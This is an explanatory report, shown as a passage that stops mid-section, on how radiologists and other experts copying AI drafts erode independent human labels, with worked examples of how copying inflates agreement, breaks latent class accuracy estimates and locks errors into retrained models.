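# Loss of independent human judgment as ground truth for training and validating AI

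## The argument and the terms it uses

AI systems that do professional work mostly learn it from professionals. Radiologists mark tumours on scans, lawyers mark documents as relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit, and developers use these judgments to train models and to test them. Critics worry that if professionals stop forming judgments without AI, the judgments they record will be partly the AI's own. Later models would then learn from those judgments, and developers would have no unaided human judgments to check the results against.

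In the simplest version of the worry, a hospital's radiologists read every scan alongside an AI's draft report, change whatever seems wrong, and sign. A few years later, the hospital wants a better model and trains it on the signed reports. If the old model tends to miss a certain kind of hairline fracture, some radiologists notice the omission and correct it, but others, with forty scans still to go, sign the draft. Those scans enter the new training set labeled as having no fracture. If the hospital then tests the new model on other signed reports, the model is marked wrong when it finds a fracture the reports missed.

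Much of this department already exists. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), describe a system that ran across 12 hospitals from November 2023 to April 2024. The model drafts a report within seconds of each X-ray, the draft appears in the radiologists' dictation software, and a database logs both the draft and the final report. Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025) describes the draft as 95 percent complete. Radiologists changed more than that figure suggests. The median chest report had about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft, and the median report on other body parts had 63. Many of those changes were presumably stylistic.

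Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* reports that radiologists approved 54.6% of AI-written reports without edits at the start of the study and 60.2% by the end. A radiologist who approves a report unedited may have studied the scan and agreed with every word, or may have only glanced at it. The file looks the same in both cases. Either way, it contains an AI-shaped label, meaning one that a person recorded after seeing the AI's output.

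Huang and colleagues still had reports that radiologists wrote without AI drafts, which the imagined department lacks. Their model learned from reports written between May 1999 and June 2022, before there were any drafts. Only some radiologists used the drafts during the study, so Huang and colleagues could check the model on 10,000 new X-rays that radiologists had read without it. The argument concerns what happens when no such X-rays are left.

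Some hospitals are already collecting AI-shaped labels, meaning labels from people who have seen an AI's answer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which clinicians agree or disagree with an AI result and enter a corrected label where they disagree. Over 13 weeks at one installation, they rated 14.9% of the reports, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Clinicians have to see the AI's result to rate it, so their corrections are AI-shaped too.

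### Labels, ground truth and reference standards

Models of this sort learn by supervised learning, which means they learn from examples that come with an answer, called the label. The label may be tumour or no tumour, relevant or not relevant or, at Northwestern, a whole written report. The program takes a scan, produces an answer, measures how far that answer is from the label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this millions of times. It never has access to the patient, and each adjustment moves its answers toward the label whether or not the label is right.

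Developers hold some labelled cases back from training because a model can do well on cases it has already seen by memorising them. They use one held-back set, the validation set, to make choices during development, such as which version of the model to keep. They are supposed to leave the other, the test set, alone until the end. Huang and colleagues divided 5.9 million past X-ray studies by patient, so that no patient's scans appeared in more than one set. About 4.2 million studies went into training, 1.1 million into validation and 0.4 million into testing.

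Doctors tend to take "validation" to mean a check against what is true. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a guideline for reporting research, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) therefore advise authors to call the intermediate step "tuning" and the final step "internal testing", or "external testing" if the data come from somewhere else entirely. People who worry about the loss of human judgment mostly use "validation" as doctors do, for showing that a model works. Tuning and testing both need labels, just as training does, and this matters for their argument.

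Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct. Meteorologists used the phrase first, for what an observer sees on the ground as opposed to what an instrument senses from far away. In medicine the "truth" is typically an expert's opinion and may be mistaken, so Tejani and colleagues want authors to write "reference standard" instead. This report uses both terms, with different meanings. A reference standard is the procedure that produces the labels, such as a panel of radiologists, a biopsy, or two years of follow-up. Ground truth is the set of labels that the procedure produces, whether or not they are correct.

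The Northwestern study shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the procedure used to establish ground truth. The researchers also tested whether the model could flag a dangerous collapsed lung. For ground truth, they searched the radiologists' reports for cases in which the radiologist had described a collapsed lung and recorded alerting the medical team. The model flagged 72.7% of those cases. Collapsed lungs that the radiologist overlooked were not included, so a model would not score higher for finding them.

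Changing how the correct labels are determined can change how an AI system is judged. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people classified 50 medical images with and without AI help. Their accuracy against the dataset's original labels was 60.4% without AI and 65.3% with it. The researchers then scored the same answers against an independent radiologist standard, using only the 27 images that standard left unambiguous, and accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it. Part of the overall increase in accuracy must come from leaving out the 23 ambiguous images, so bad labels don't explain all of it. But the gain from AI fell from 4.9 to 2.4 percentage points, so a vendor with only the original labels would have advertised about twice the benefit.

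### The argument of Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau

The fullest early statement of the argument is *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, published in the *Arizona Law Review* in 2019 by Froomkin (a law professor), Kerr (a scholar of technology and ethics) and Pineau (a computer scientist). A. Michael Froomkin had announced a draft in February 2018, in *New Paper ‘When AIs Outperform Doctors’*, and he and colleagues republished the article in 2025 as a chapter of *Robot Law: Volume II*. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau suppose that a machine will some day be measurably better than doctors at some diagnostic task, raising fewer false alarms, missing less disease, or both, without doing worse on either measure. They then describe a problem that results from this success.

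The pressure to rely on machine diagnosis comes from malpractice law. American courts ask whether a doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and new technology can raise that standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand found it negligent for a tugboat to sail without a working radio that could pick up storm warnings, although carrying one was not yet the custom. Doctors could long defend themselves by citing custom more easily than tugboat owners could, but state courts have been weakening that defense, and they required X-rays for suspected fractures very soon after X-rays became available. Once a machine diagnoses better than people do, a hospital that relies on people runs a legal risk, and so does a doctor who overrules the machine. Cost would favor the machine even without that risk.

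In the article's scenario, the doctors then disappear. Hospitals at first pay for both the machine and a physician to check it, which saves nothing. They give each remaining physician more cases until the check catches little beyond absurd errors, and eventually they stop checking. Students pick other specialties, and medical schools spend their money elsewhere. The article's evidence that students are turning away is thin and mixed. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of displacement put many students off radiology, but in the United States the share of applicants choosing diagnostic radiology in 2017–2018 was the highest since 2010.

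At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues found that AI drafts saved about 29 seconds per X-ray, or 15.5% of the time a report takes. Reviewers rated 800 reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The time saved is reason enough to show radiologists the AI's answer. This suggests that labels shaped by AI can accumulate long before any court treats the machine as the standard of care, even if no radiologist loses their job.

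The effect of losing doctors on the data depends on how much of their work the machine takes over. If it takes over only diagnosis and doctors still choose the treatment, the system works well until it needs new labels. Froomkin and colleagues give the example of a new scanner that takes sharper pictures. A radiologist who could recognise tumours on the old images would recognise them on the new ones, and might learn to see things that were invisible before. A model would need a new set of labelled images, but by then the people who could have labelled them would have retired or never trained. The model would also need new labels if doctors wanted to catch tumours earlier, when they are smaller, or if medicine revised its understanding of a disease and old cases had to be regraded.

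The article discusses a way around this problem that works in some cases. Developers can photograph the same patch of skin with the old camera and the new one, have the old model diagnose the first photograph, and use its diagnosis to label the second. This places little burden on patients, but doing the same with CT scans would expose many of them to a second dose of radiation, so the article rules it out for radiology.

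They also write that a sharper image is completely new to a machine-learning system. That claim now looks too strong. The Northwestern model resizes every X-ray to a standard format, and it learned from 23 years of images from both portable and fixed machines, so a sharper scanner would probably not make it much less accurate. But a model that shrinks the new images to the old size gains nothing from the new scanner. To use the extra detail, somebody has to decide what the newly visible specks are. The old model can't do this because it never saw them, so the example still supports the argument in this case.

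The situation is worse if the AI also chooses the treatment, because its choices then determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If it always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, there will be no new data on how those patients would have done with radiation, and a better use for radiation will stay undiscovered. The model's outputs thus determine the data on which developers train and test its successor, which creates a closed loop. The article borrows a comparison from policing. If a department has patrolled minority neighbourhoods too heavily, its arrest records reflect its patrols. A model trained on those records sends officers back to the same streets, and the arrests they make there seem to confirm the model.

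A diagnostic system can't simply learn from its mistakes as a program that plays the board game Go does. The Go program improves by playing against itself because the rules settle who has won, but no such rules settle whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. Somebody has to define what counts as a mistake, and the evidence of one may take years to appear, or may never appear if the patient dies of something else. Froomkin and colleagues concede that doctors face a version of this problem without any AI, since ethics forbids them to withhold treatment from a control group of people with a deadly disease. Doctors can, however, criticise one another. Froomkin and colleagues worry about a "diagnostic monoculture", in which a whole specialty relies on one mechanical way of diagnosing and the disagreement that might have exposed an error no longer occurs.

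They say explicitly that retraining in a closed loop need not make a system worse, and they distance themselves from a writer who held that algorithms must eventually decay. They ask whether anyone could be confident that the machine was still as good as when it proved good enough to adopt. They think the system is more likely to stall than to decline, repeating its early choices when a better path exists. In *‘When AIs Outperform Doctors’ Published*, Froomkin allowed that reasonable people could disagree about how probable the bad outcome is. But if it happened, he wrote, "there's no way the system itself would warn us", at least with the technology of the time.

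The argument claims only a lack of confidence, which makes it hard to refute but also limits what it can justify. A simulation in which a closed loop stays accurate does not refute it, because whoever runs the simulation knows the true labels and a hospital would not. But a lack of confidence is a weaker objection to a machine that the authors suppose is saving lives today. After considering control groups, looser liability for doctors who overrule the machine, and a tax to pay for a standing corps of experts, they settle on a legal duty to keep a physician meaningfully involved in every diagnosis, even though they call it expensive.

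An early reply to the draft, on the website of Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, saw no problem. It argued that diagnoses sort patients into categories people invented, and that doctors cannot be removed from the process because they decide afterwards whether the sorting was correct. It expected the real difficulty to come later, when a system starts recommending treatments without being able to explain why. The reply is right that somebody has to decide, but it assumes that doctors will still have the skill to do so and will form their own opinions, even though they will find the AI's diagnosis already in the chart.

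### The five premises

Put more generally, so that it covers law and software as well as medicine, the argument runs as follows.

1. Models need expert judgments as ground truth, both for training and for testing.
2. A judgment that a professional forms with the AI's output in view is not independent, because the AI's errors can cause the professional's.
3. Retraining a model on such judgments preserves the earlier model's errors, an effect known here as lock-in.
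4. If nobody works without AI, there is no baseline, meaning no record of how well unaided people perform against which to compare the AI.
5. So when a professional departs from the AI's output and is right, nobody can show that the professional was right.

Froomkin and colleagues focus mostly on the need for expert labels and the danger of retraining without them. They say much less about independence, because in their scenario the loop closes when the doctors leave. At Northwestern, doctors still sign every report. Whether their signatures can serve as ground truth depends almost entirely on how seeing the draft affects their judgment, so the argument relies more on premise 2 now than it did in 2019.

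The premises about checking can also hold when those about training do not. A hospital that never retrains its model does not risk lock-in, but it still has no baseline if all its radiologists work with the AI on. It also cannot tell whether a radiologist who overrules the AI is right without evidence other than opinion, such as a biopsy.

The claim that models need expert judgments has become less secure since the article appeared. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists several clinical models whose benchmark results improved after they were trained on the scores of an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. None of the studies prospectively compared the judge's labels with clinicians' labels on clinical measures independent of the judge, and the paper advises hospitals to ask vendors where their training labels came from.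 If training on AI judges works, developers will need fewer doctors to build a model, but they will still need a way to check whether the judge was right.

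## Independent judgment, and how it differs from accurate judgment

According to premise 2, a radiologist who has read the AI's draft no longer gives an independent judgment. In everyday speech an independent judge is somebody with no stake in the verdict. The argument needs a narrower meaning, which statisticians call conditional independence: given the true state of the case, the expert's chance of being wrong is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. With T for the true state, this is

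P(expert wrong | AI wrong, T) = P(expert wrong | AI right, T)

Among patients who have a fracture, a radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's if she misses, say, one in ten of the fractures the AI found and also one in ten of those it missed. If she misses one in ten of those it found but half of those it missed, her errors are not independent. Two competent readers looking at the same bone agree on most cases anyway, so the definition holds the true state fixed to isolate whether they tend to make errors on the same cases.

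A judgment can be independent of the AI and still be inaccurate, as when someone diagnoses fractures by tossing a coin. A radiologist who signs every draft from an AI that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but her judgments are not independent, so they can't be used to find any of the AI's mistakes.

Seeing the AI's output can make experts more accurate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, and those working without it found 5.0. A hospital that wanted the most accurate label for each mammogram would probably prefer the labels made with AI, but those labels would be worse for finding where that AI goes wrong.

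A biased judgment can still be independent. A radiologist who calls every doubtful shadow a tumour is biased, but if she hasn't seen the AI's answer, she does so whether or not the AI flagged the shadow. A developer can discover this habit by comparing her judgments with her colleagues', and then correct for it.

Hiding the AI's output from the expert prevents the AI from causing the expert's errors, but the equation above may still not hold, because some cases are hard for both the expert and the AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI. So on the cases the AI got wrong, unaided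 pathologists were wrong at least two-thirds of the time, presumably far above their usual error rate.

Errors can also coincide because of how the AI learned. The knee X-ray study *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* used an AI trained on labels from the same public repository that supplied the original answer key. If those labels leave out mild arthritis, the AI learns to leave it out too, and anyone who agrees with the AI is scored as correct, even without having copied it. For premise 2, a judgment is independent if the person formed it without seeing the AI's output. This rules out copying, but errors can still coincide because a case is hard for both the person and the AI, or because the AI was trained on labels from the same source as the answer key.

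### What copying does to agreement

Suppose an AI and an expert answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 scans. Each is right on 90% of the scans, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the scans, and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer because there are only two options, so they agree on 82% of the scans.

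Now suppose the expert gets busy and adopts the AI's answer in 80% of cases, picked without regard to difficulty, while judging the other 20% as carefully as before. The expert and the AI agree in every copied case and in 82% of the rest, so their overall agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 96.4%. The expert is still right in 90% of cases, because the answers she copies are also right 90% of the time.

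| Of 1,000 cases | Expert never copies | Expert copies 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 882 |
| Only the AI right | 90 | 18 |
| Only the expert right | 90 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 82 |

The AI makes 100 errors whether or not the expert copies its answers. Her labels contradict 90 of them when she never copies and 18 when she copies. A hospital that investigated the disagreements would find the expert right in half of them in both situations. It would notice only that there were fewer disagreements when she copied, and might well take that as good news.

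The AI's true accuracy is 90%. A developer who scored it against this expert's labels would get 82% if she never copied the AI, because her independent mistakes make it look worse than it is, and an inflated 96.4% if she did copy. A vendor has good reason to investigate a score that is too low, but nobody involved has much reason to question one that is too high.

Asking more experts helps a lot if they don't copy the AI. If three independent experts are each right in 90% of cases, their majority is right in 97.2% and contradicts 97 of the AI's 100 errors. If each expert instead copies the AI in a random 80% of cases, selected separately for each expert, the majority is right in only 90.7%. It contradicts fewer than 9 of the AI's errors, about half as many as one such expert would alone, because an expert who judges a case independently is usually outvoted by two who copied.

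Real experts presumably copy the AI more when they are unsure, so real figures would differ. The size of the difference would depend on whether the AI gets those same cases wrong.

### Whether human labels were ever good enough to lose

Experts disagreed about labels long before AI drafts arrived, and the disagreement was sometimes substantial. CheXpert is a large public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford that many developers use to train and test their models. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty (2026)* gives the votes of five radiologists who separately read its 500 test images. On whether the patient had atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all five said yes for 32 images and no for 200. They disagreed on the other 268, more than half of the set.

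For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists checked the published labels of 120 CheXpert images and disagreed on 23. In 21 of those, one accepted the disease on the label, while the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the disease.

The "independent radiologist standard" for the knee X-rays is not much more reliable. The panel consisted of one board-certified radiologist and two residents. Before they met to settle their differences, their agreement on whether a knee was arthritic had a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call the panel a competing expert reference and don't claim to have shown that it is better than the original labels.

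Hospitals run into this problem when they buy AI. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf) describes how radiology managers at a large American hospital evaluated five AI tools over 11 months in 2019. All five had impressive accuracy figures, measured against labels from qualified experts. The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own patients, with labels from its own experts. None met expectations, and one manager called a brain-tumour tool's outlines "atrocious".

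Looking for an explanation, the managers began to doubt the labels. One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. No further test can settle a child's true bone age, so radiologists estimate it by comparing the X-ray with an atlas, and different hospitals use different atlases. For a chest X-ray tool, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered the cases that the tool would move up the queue. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels record what experts decide but not how they decide it, such as by comparing one kind of scan with another. But the hospital's trials also relied on uncertain labels, so some of the failures may show only that two groups of experts had different habits, as one manager suspected about the bone-age tool.

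Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices. In a well-known mushroom dataset, the labelers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and developers have treated them as poisonous ever since. In another example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 kinds of terrain reached 74% accuracy. After the researchers merged these into five kinds, a retrained model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that the right set of labels depends on what people decide the map is for.

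Human labels are noisy and depend on convention, but when people judge independently, their errors can be found by comparing their answers. We lose that check when AI starts to shape the labels. Researchers know that CheXpert is noisy because radiologists read its images separately and gave different answers. If the second radiologist had copied the first in 80% of cases, the 23 disagreements would have fallen to about five, and the labels would have looked fairly clean. Because the hospital's managers had experts who could give a second opinion, they discovered that their five tools were disappointing. Independent judgments also reveal conventions. When two hospitals use different atlases, their bone ages differ and somebody asks why. If both copy one AI, they adopt its atlas without anyone having chosen it.

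Averaging experts' judgments removes only the errors they don't share. If every radiologist learned the same outdated rule in medical school, a hundred of them could read a scan without AI and all make the same mistake. When radiologists copy the AI's answers, hospitals lose a way to find some errors, and how much they lose depends on how varied the profession's opinions were to begin with.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the right answers

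If two raters err independently, a statistician can also work out how accurate each one is without knowing the correct answer to any case. Hui and Walter showed how to do this in 1980, and veterinary researchers still use their method when no perfect test exists.

Two raters in one clinic can produce four results: both say yes, both say no, or they disagree in one of two ways. The shares of the four results add up to 100%, so they supply only three separate facts. Three facts can't determine the five unknowns, which are each rater's sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the rater calls diseased), each rater's specificity (the share of healthy cases the rater calls healthy), and the share of the clinic's patients who have the disease. A second clinic, where the disease is more or less common, adds three facts but only one unknown, its own share of diseased patients. That makes six facts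 and six unknowns, and the equations have a solution.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for the share of cases in which both raters say yes, where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is the share with the disease:

P(both yes) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

The first part counts diseased animals that both tests catch, and the second counts healthy animals that both wrongly flag. The method assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test performs equally well in both, and that the tests err independently. The last assumption allows the formula to multiply Se₁ by Se₂. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that independence means that, once you know whether an animal is infected, knowing the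 result of one test doesn't help you predict the result of the other.

Dawid and Skene published a related method in 1979 for several clinicians who rate the same patients. It starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority's, and estimates each clinician's error rates against those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the clinicians who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. In its usual form, it also assumes that the clinicians' errors are independent. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies Hui and Walter's approach to machine-learning classifiers so that developers can monitor them on unlabelled data.

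The method fails when one rater copies the other. Suppose the AI and the expert from the earlier example, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, work at a screening clinic where 10% of patients have the disease and a referral clinic where 50% do. If they err independently, both diagnose the disease in 9% of patients at the screening clinic and 41% at the referral clinic, and they disagree on 18% at each. From those figures, and assuming that both raters do better than chance, the method correctly estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity at 90%.

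If the expert copies the AI 80% of the time, both say yes in 16.2% of cases at the screening clinic and 48.2% at the other, and they disagree in only 3.6% at each. The method then estimates a sensitivity and specificity of about 98.2% for both the AI and the expert, and a disease rate at the screening clinic of 16.8% instead of 10%. These estimates are wrong because the method treats rare disagreement as evidence of rare error, and copying makes disagreement rare without making errors rare. The statistician can't detect the problem from the data, because the wrong estimates fit the figures perfectly and would still fit if more clinics were added.

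Statisticians have long known that independence often fails. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* lists two ordinary reasons: two tests may measure the same substance, or all the tests may do worse on mild cases. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Heavy copying can reverse that finding. In the example, treating the expert as the truth gives the AI 96.4%, while the method that assumes independence gives it 98.2%, which is further from the true figure of 90%.

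A statistician who knew the copying rate could correct for it, but signed reports don't show that rate, so somebody has to measure it by experiment.

### How much experts copy

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including what one can see for oneself. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

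| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the two less experienced groups had read mammograms for an average of 5 and 13 months. The very experienced group averaged almost 11 years but had only five members.

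These figures give a rough copying rate. Suppose a radiologist copies the AI's suggestion in some share of cases and otherwise judges for herself. The cases she copies are all correct when the suggestions are right and all incorrect when they are wrong. If the two sets of mammograms are equally hard, her own judgments are equally accurate in both, so the share she copies is her accuracy with right suggestions minus her accuracy with wrong ones. That comes to about 60% for the inexperienced radiologists, 57% for the moderately experienced and 37% for the very experienced. All three are below the 80% in the worked example. At a copying rate of 37%, the expert in that example would contradict 57 of the AI's 100 errors, and at 60%, 36 of them.

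Sánchez warns against applying the results to ordinary screening. The study used no real AI, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Also, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than hospitals would see from a system in use. Dratsch and colleagues also never had the radiologists read the mammograms without suggestions, so some of the wrong ratings may have had nothing to do with them.

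*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoids two of these weaknesses. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The cancers that the AI missed are like the hairline fracture that a draft report leaves out. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. If copying explains the whole drop, the readers copied the AI's miss about 45% of the time.

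The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those healthy patients without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did with AI, although it marked three spots, each with a fairly low suspicion score. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. All ten read the cases first without AI and then with it, so part of either change could come from seeing the cases again. The test set also contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

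Other recent studies suggest that experience protects readers, at least against the AI's false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans where the AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Beginners were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of those spots without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both with and without AI. Two radiologists told the researchers that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to order follow-up on an AI finding they doubted. The AI would then have influenced their signed recommendation even though their opinion was independent.

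Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 trainee radiologists. When the AI's estimate of cancer risk was wrong, the share of cases in which early trainees chose the right next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the share for advanced trainees hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The trainees judged written descriptions produced by ChatGPT, without images, so the study shows how they weigh advice but offers little evidence about how they look at scans.

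Some studies find much smaller effects, but the size depends on which cases the researchers include in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, saw the AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. They abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, but the 560 include cases where the AI was right and couldn't have misled them. The lung pathologists changed from right to wrong in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings. But there were at most 39 readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right without it, so the pathologists gave a wrong answer in at least three in ten of these. Some of the 12 may reflect ordinary inconsistency between one session and the next.

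*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy et al., 2026) provides better evidence against wholesale copying. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, and they corrected more errors when told whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist. Most of that extra scrutiny went to false alarms. Across both AI and human first readers, they removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers.

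Radiologists can readily disagree with a model's suggestions when the task invites it. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists voted on a language model's suggested labels for 1,000 chest X-rays. In 619 cases, most of them did not fully agree with the labels, although that total includes votes for "agree mostly". They had been asked for their opinion of the labels, which is a different task from signing dozens of drafts in a morning.

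People copy advice from other people as well as from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Hospitals have always had junior doctors who defer to the consultant. But different consultants make different mistakes, while one AI can give every reader in 12 hospitals the same wrong advice.

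Together, the studies leave little doubt that experts copy AI output, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. For ground truth, missed findings are probably the greatest concern, because nothing on the screen prompts the expert to look again.

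### Scoring AI against the reports of radiologists who may have seen it

Hospitals already check AI systems against reports that those systems may have influenced. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a national registry that monitors how AI products perform after hospitals install them. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each hospital submits the AI's results and the text of the radiologists' reports. A large language model extracts findings from each report, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the skull. The registry compares these findings with the AI's results and shows the hospital how often the two agree.

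ACR calls the language model's answers "surrogate ground truth" because the model inferred them from the report and no radiologist has annotated them. ACR also warns that language models can hallucinate. Neither the FAQs nor the launch announcement, *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*, mentions whether the radiologist had seen the AI's result before writing the report. The registry covers AI that is part of the clinical workflow, so in many hospitals the radiologist probably had seen it.

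Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) are more explicit about a similar system in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. They checked a commercial detector of bleeding in the skull by using language models to read the reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Radiologists could see all of the detector's results as they dictated those reports. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge "incorporation bias", which arises when the result of a test becomes part of the standard for evaluating that test. They also explain that hospitals settle for reports because checking scans by hand costs too much and radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work.

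Radiology reports would be an imperfect standard even if no radiologist had ever used AI. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) documents significant disagreement between radiologists who labelled chest X-rays and radiologists who labelled the reports on them. Similarly, in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), two people who looked at 650 X-rays marked fluid around the lungs in 122 and 114 of them, while two who worked from the reports marked it in 92 and 93. Anyone who goes back to the images can see these errors, but when radiologists copy an AI's answer, their agreement with it looks like evidence that the AI is right.

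Watching agreement over time doesn't solve the problem. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform at two NHS hospital trusts, where eight readers accepted or rejected an AI's findings over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suggest in their summary that the rise reflects growing automation bias, but later concede that without ground truth they cannot tell copying from well-earned trust in the AI.

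Assess-AI also compares each hospital's agreement rate with national benchmarks. If two hospitals used the AI from the worked example, one whose radiologists never copied its answers would report 82% agreement, and one whose radiologists copied them in four cases out of five would report 96.4%. The registry would rank the same AI higher at the second hospital. ACR also expects developers to use the data to improve later versions of their products, which could carry copied answers into the next model.

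## Retraining models on labels that AI has shaped

According to premise 3, when experts copy their labels from an AI, the next model trained on those labels learns the AI's errors. Whether that happens depends mainly on how often the experts copy and what else the developer puts in the training set.

### When an error survives retraining

Suppose an AI always misses one type of case, such as the hairline fracture in the imagined radiology department. An expert who judges such a case for herself gets it right 90% of the time, and she copies the AI in a share c of cases. All the labels she copies are wrong and 90% of the rest are right, so the share of correct new labels is

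0.9 × (1 − c)

A model that gives the same answer to every case of this type makes the fewest errors in training if it gives the majority's answer. It therefore learns to report the fracture only if more than half of the labels report it:

0.9 × (1 − c) > 0.5, or c < 1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 44%

If experts copy the old model's answer in 30% of cases, 630 of every 1,000 labels for these fractures are correct, and the new model finds the fracture. If they copy it in 60% of cases, only 360 labels are correct, and the new model still misses the fracture despite those 360 corrections.

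Whether or not retraining corrects the error, the result tends to last. Once a model reports the fracture, experts who copy it are correct, and at a copying rate of 60% the share of correct labels rises to 96%. If the new model still misses the fracture, the next batch of labels will again be 36% correct, and the next retraining will fail for the same reason. The error persists without growing, which fits Froomkin and colleagues' view that such a system is more likely to stall than to decline.

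The threshold is lower for cases that people also find hard. If unaided experts are right with probability a, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2a), which is 44% when a is 90% and 30% when a is 71%. For cancers the AI missed, Taib and colleagues reported medians of 71% for readers without AI and 39% for readers with it. At those rates, a model that learned the majority label would learn to find such cancers if trained on the unaided labels and to miss them if trained on the aided ones.

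Many real models output a probability instead of a yes or no. If 36% of the training labels for these cases were correct, a well-calibrated model would give them a 36% chance of fracture. A hospital that investigates anything above 10% would then catch the fractures unless the copying rate exceeded 89%. Copying also does less harm if the old model is only sometimes wrong. If it caught three in ten of the fractures, the copying rate above which a yes-or-no model would miss them would rise from 44% to 67%.

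### Keeping old labels and reweighting new ones

Developers can raise the threshold by keeping labels from before the AI was in use. If these make up a share w of the labels for this type of case, and 90% of them are right, the share of correct labels becomes 0.9 × (1 − (1 − w)c).

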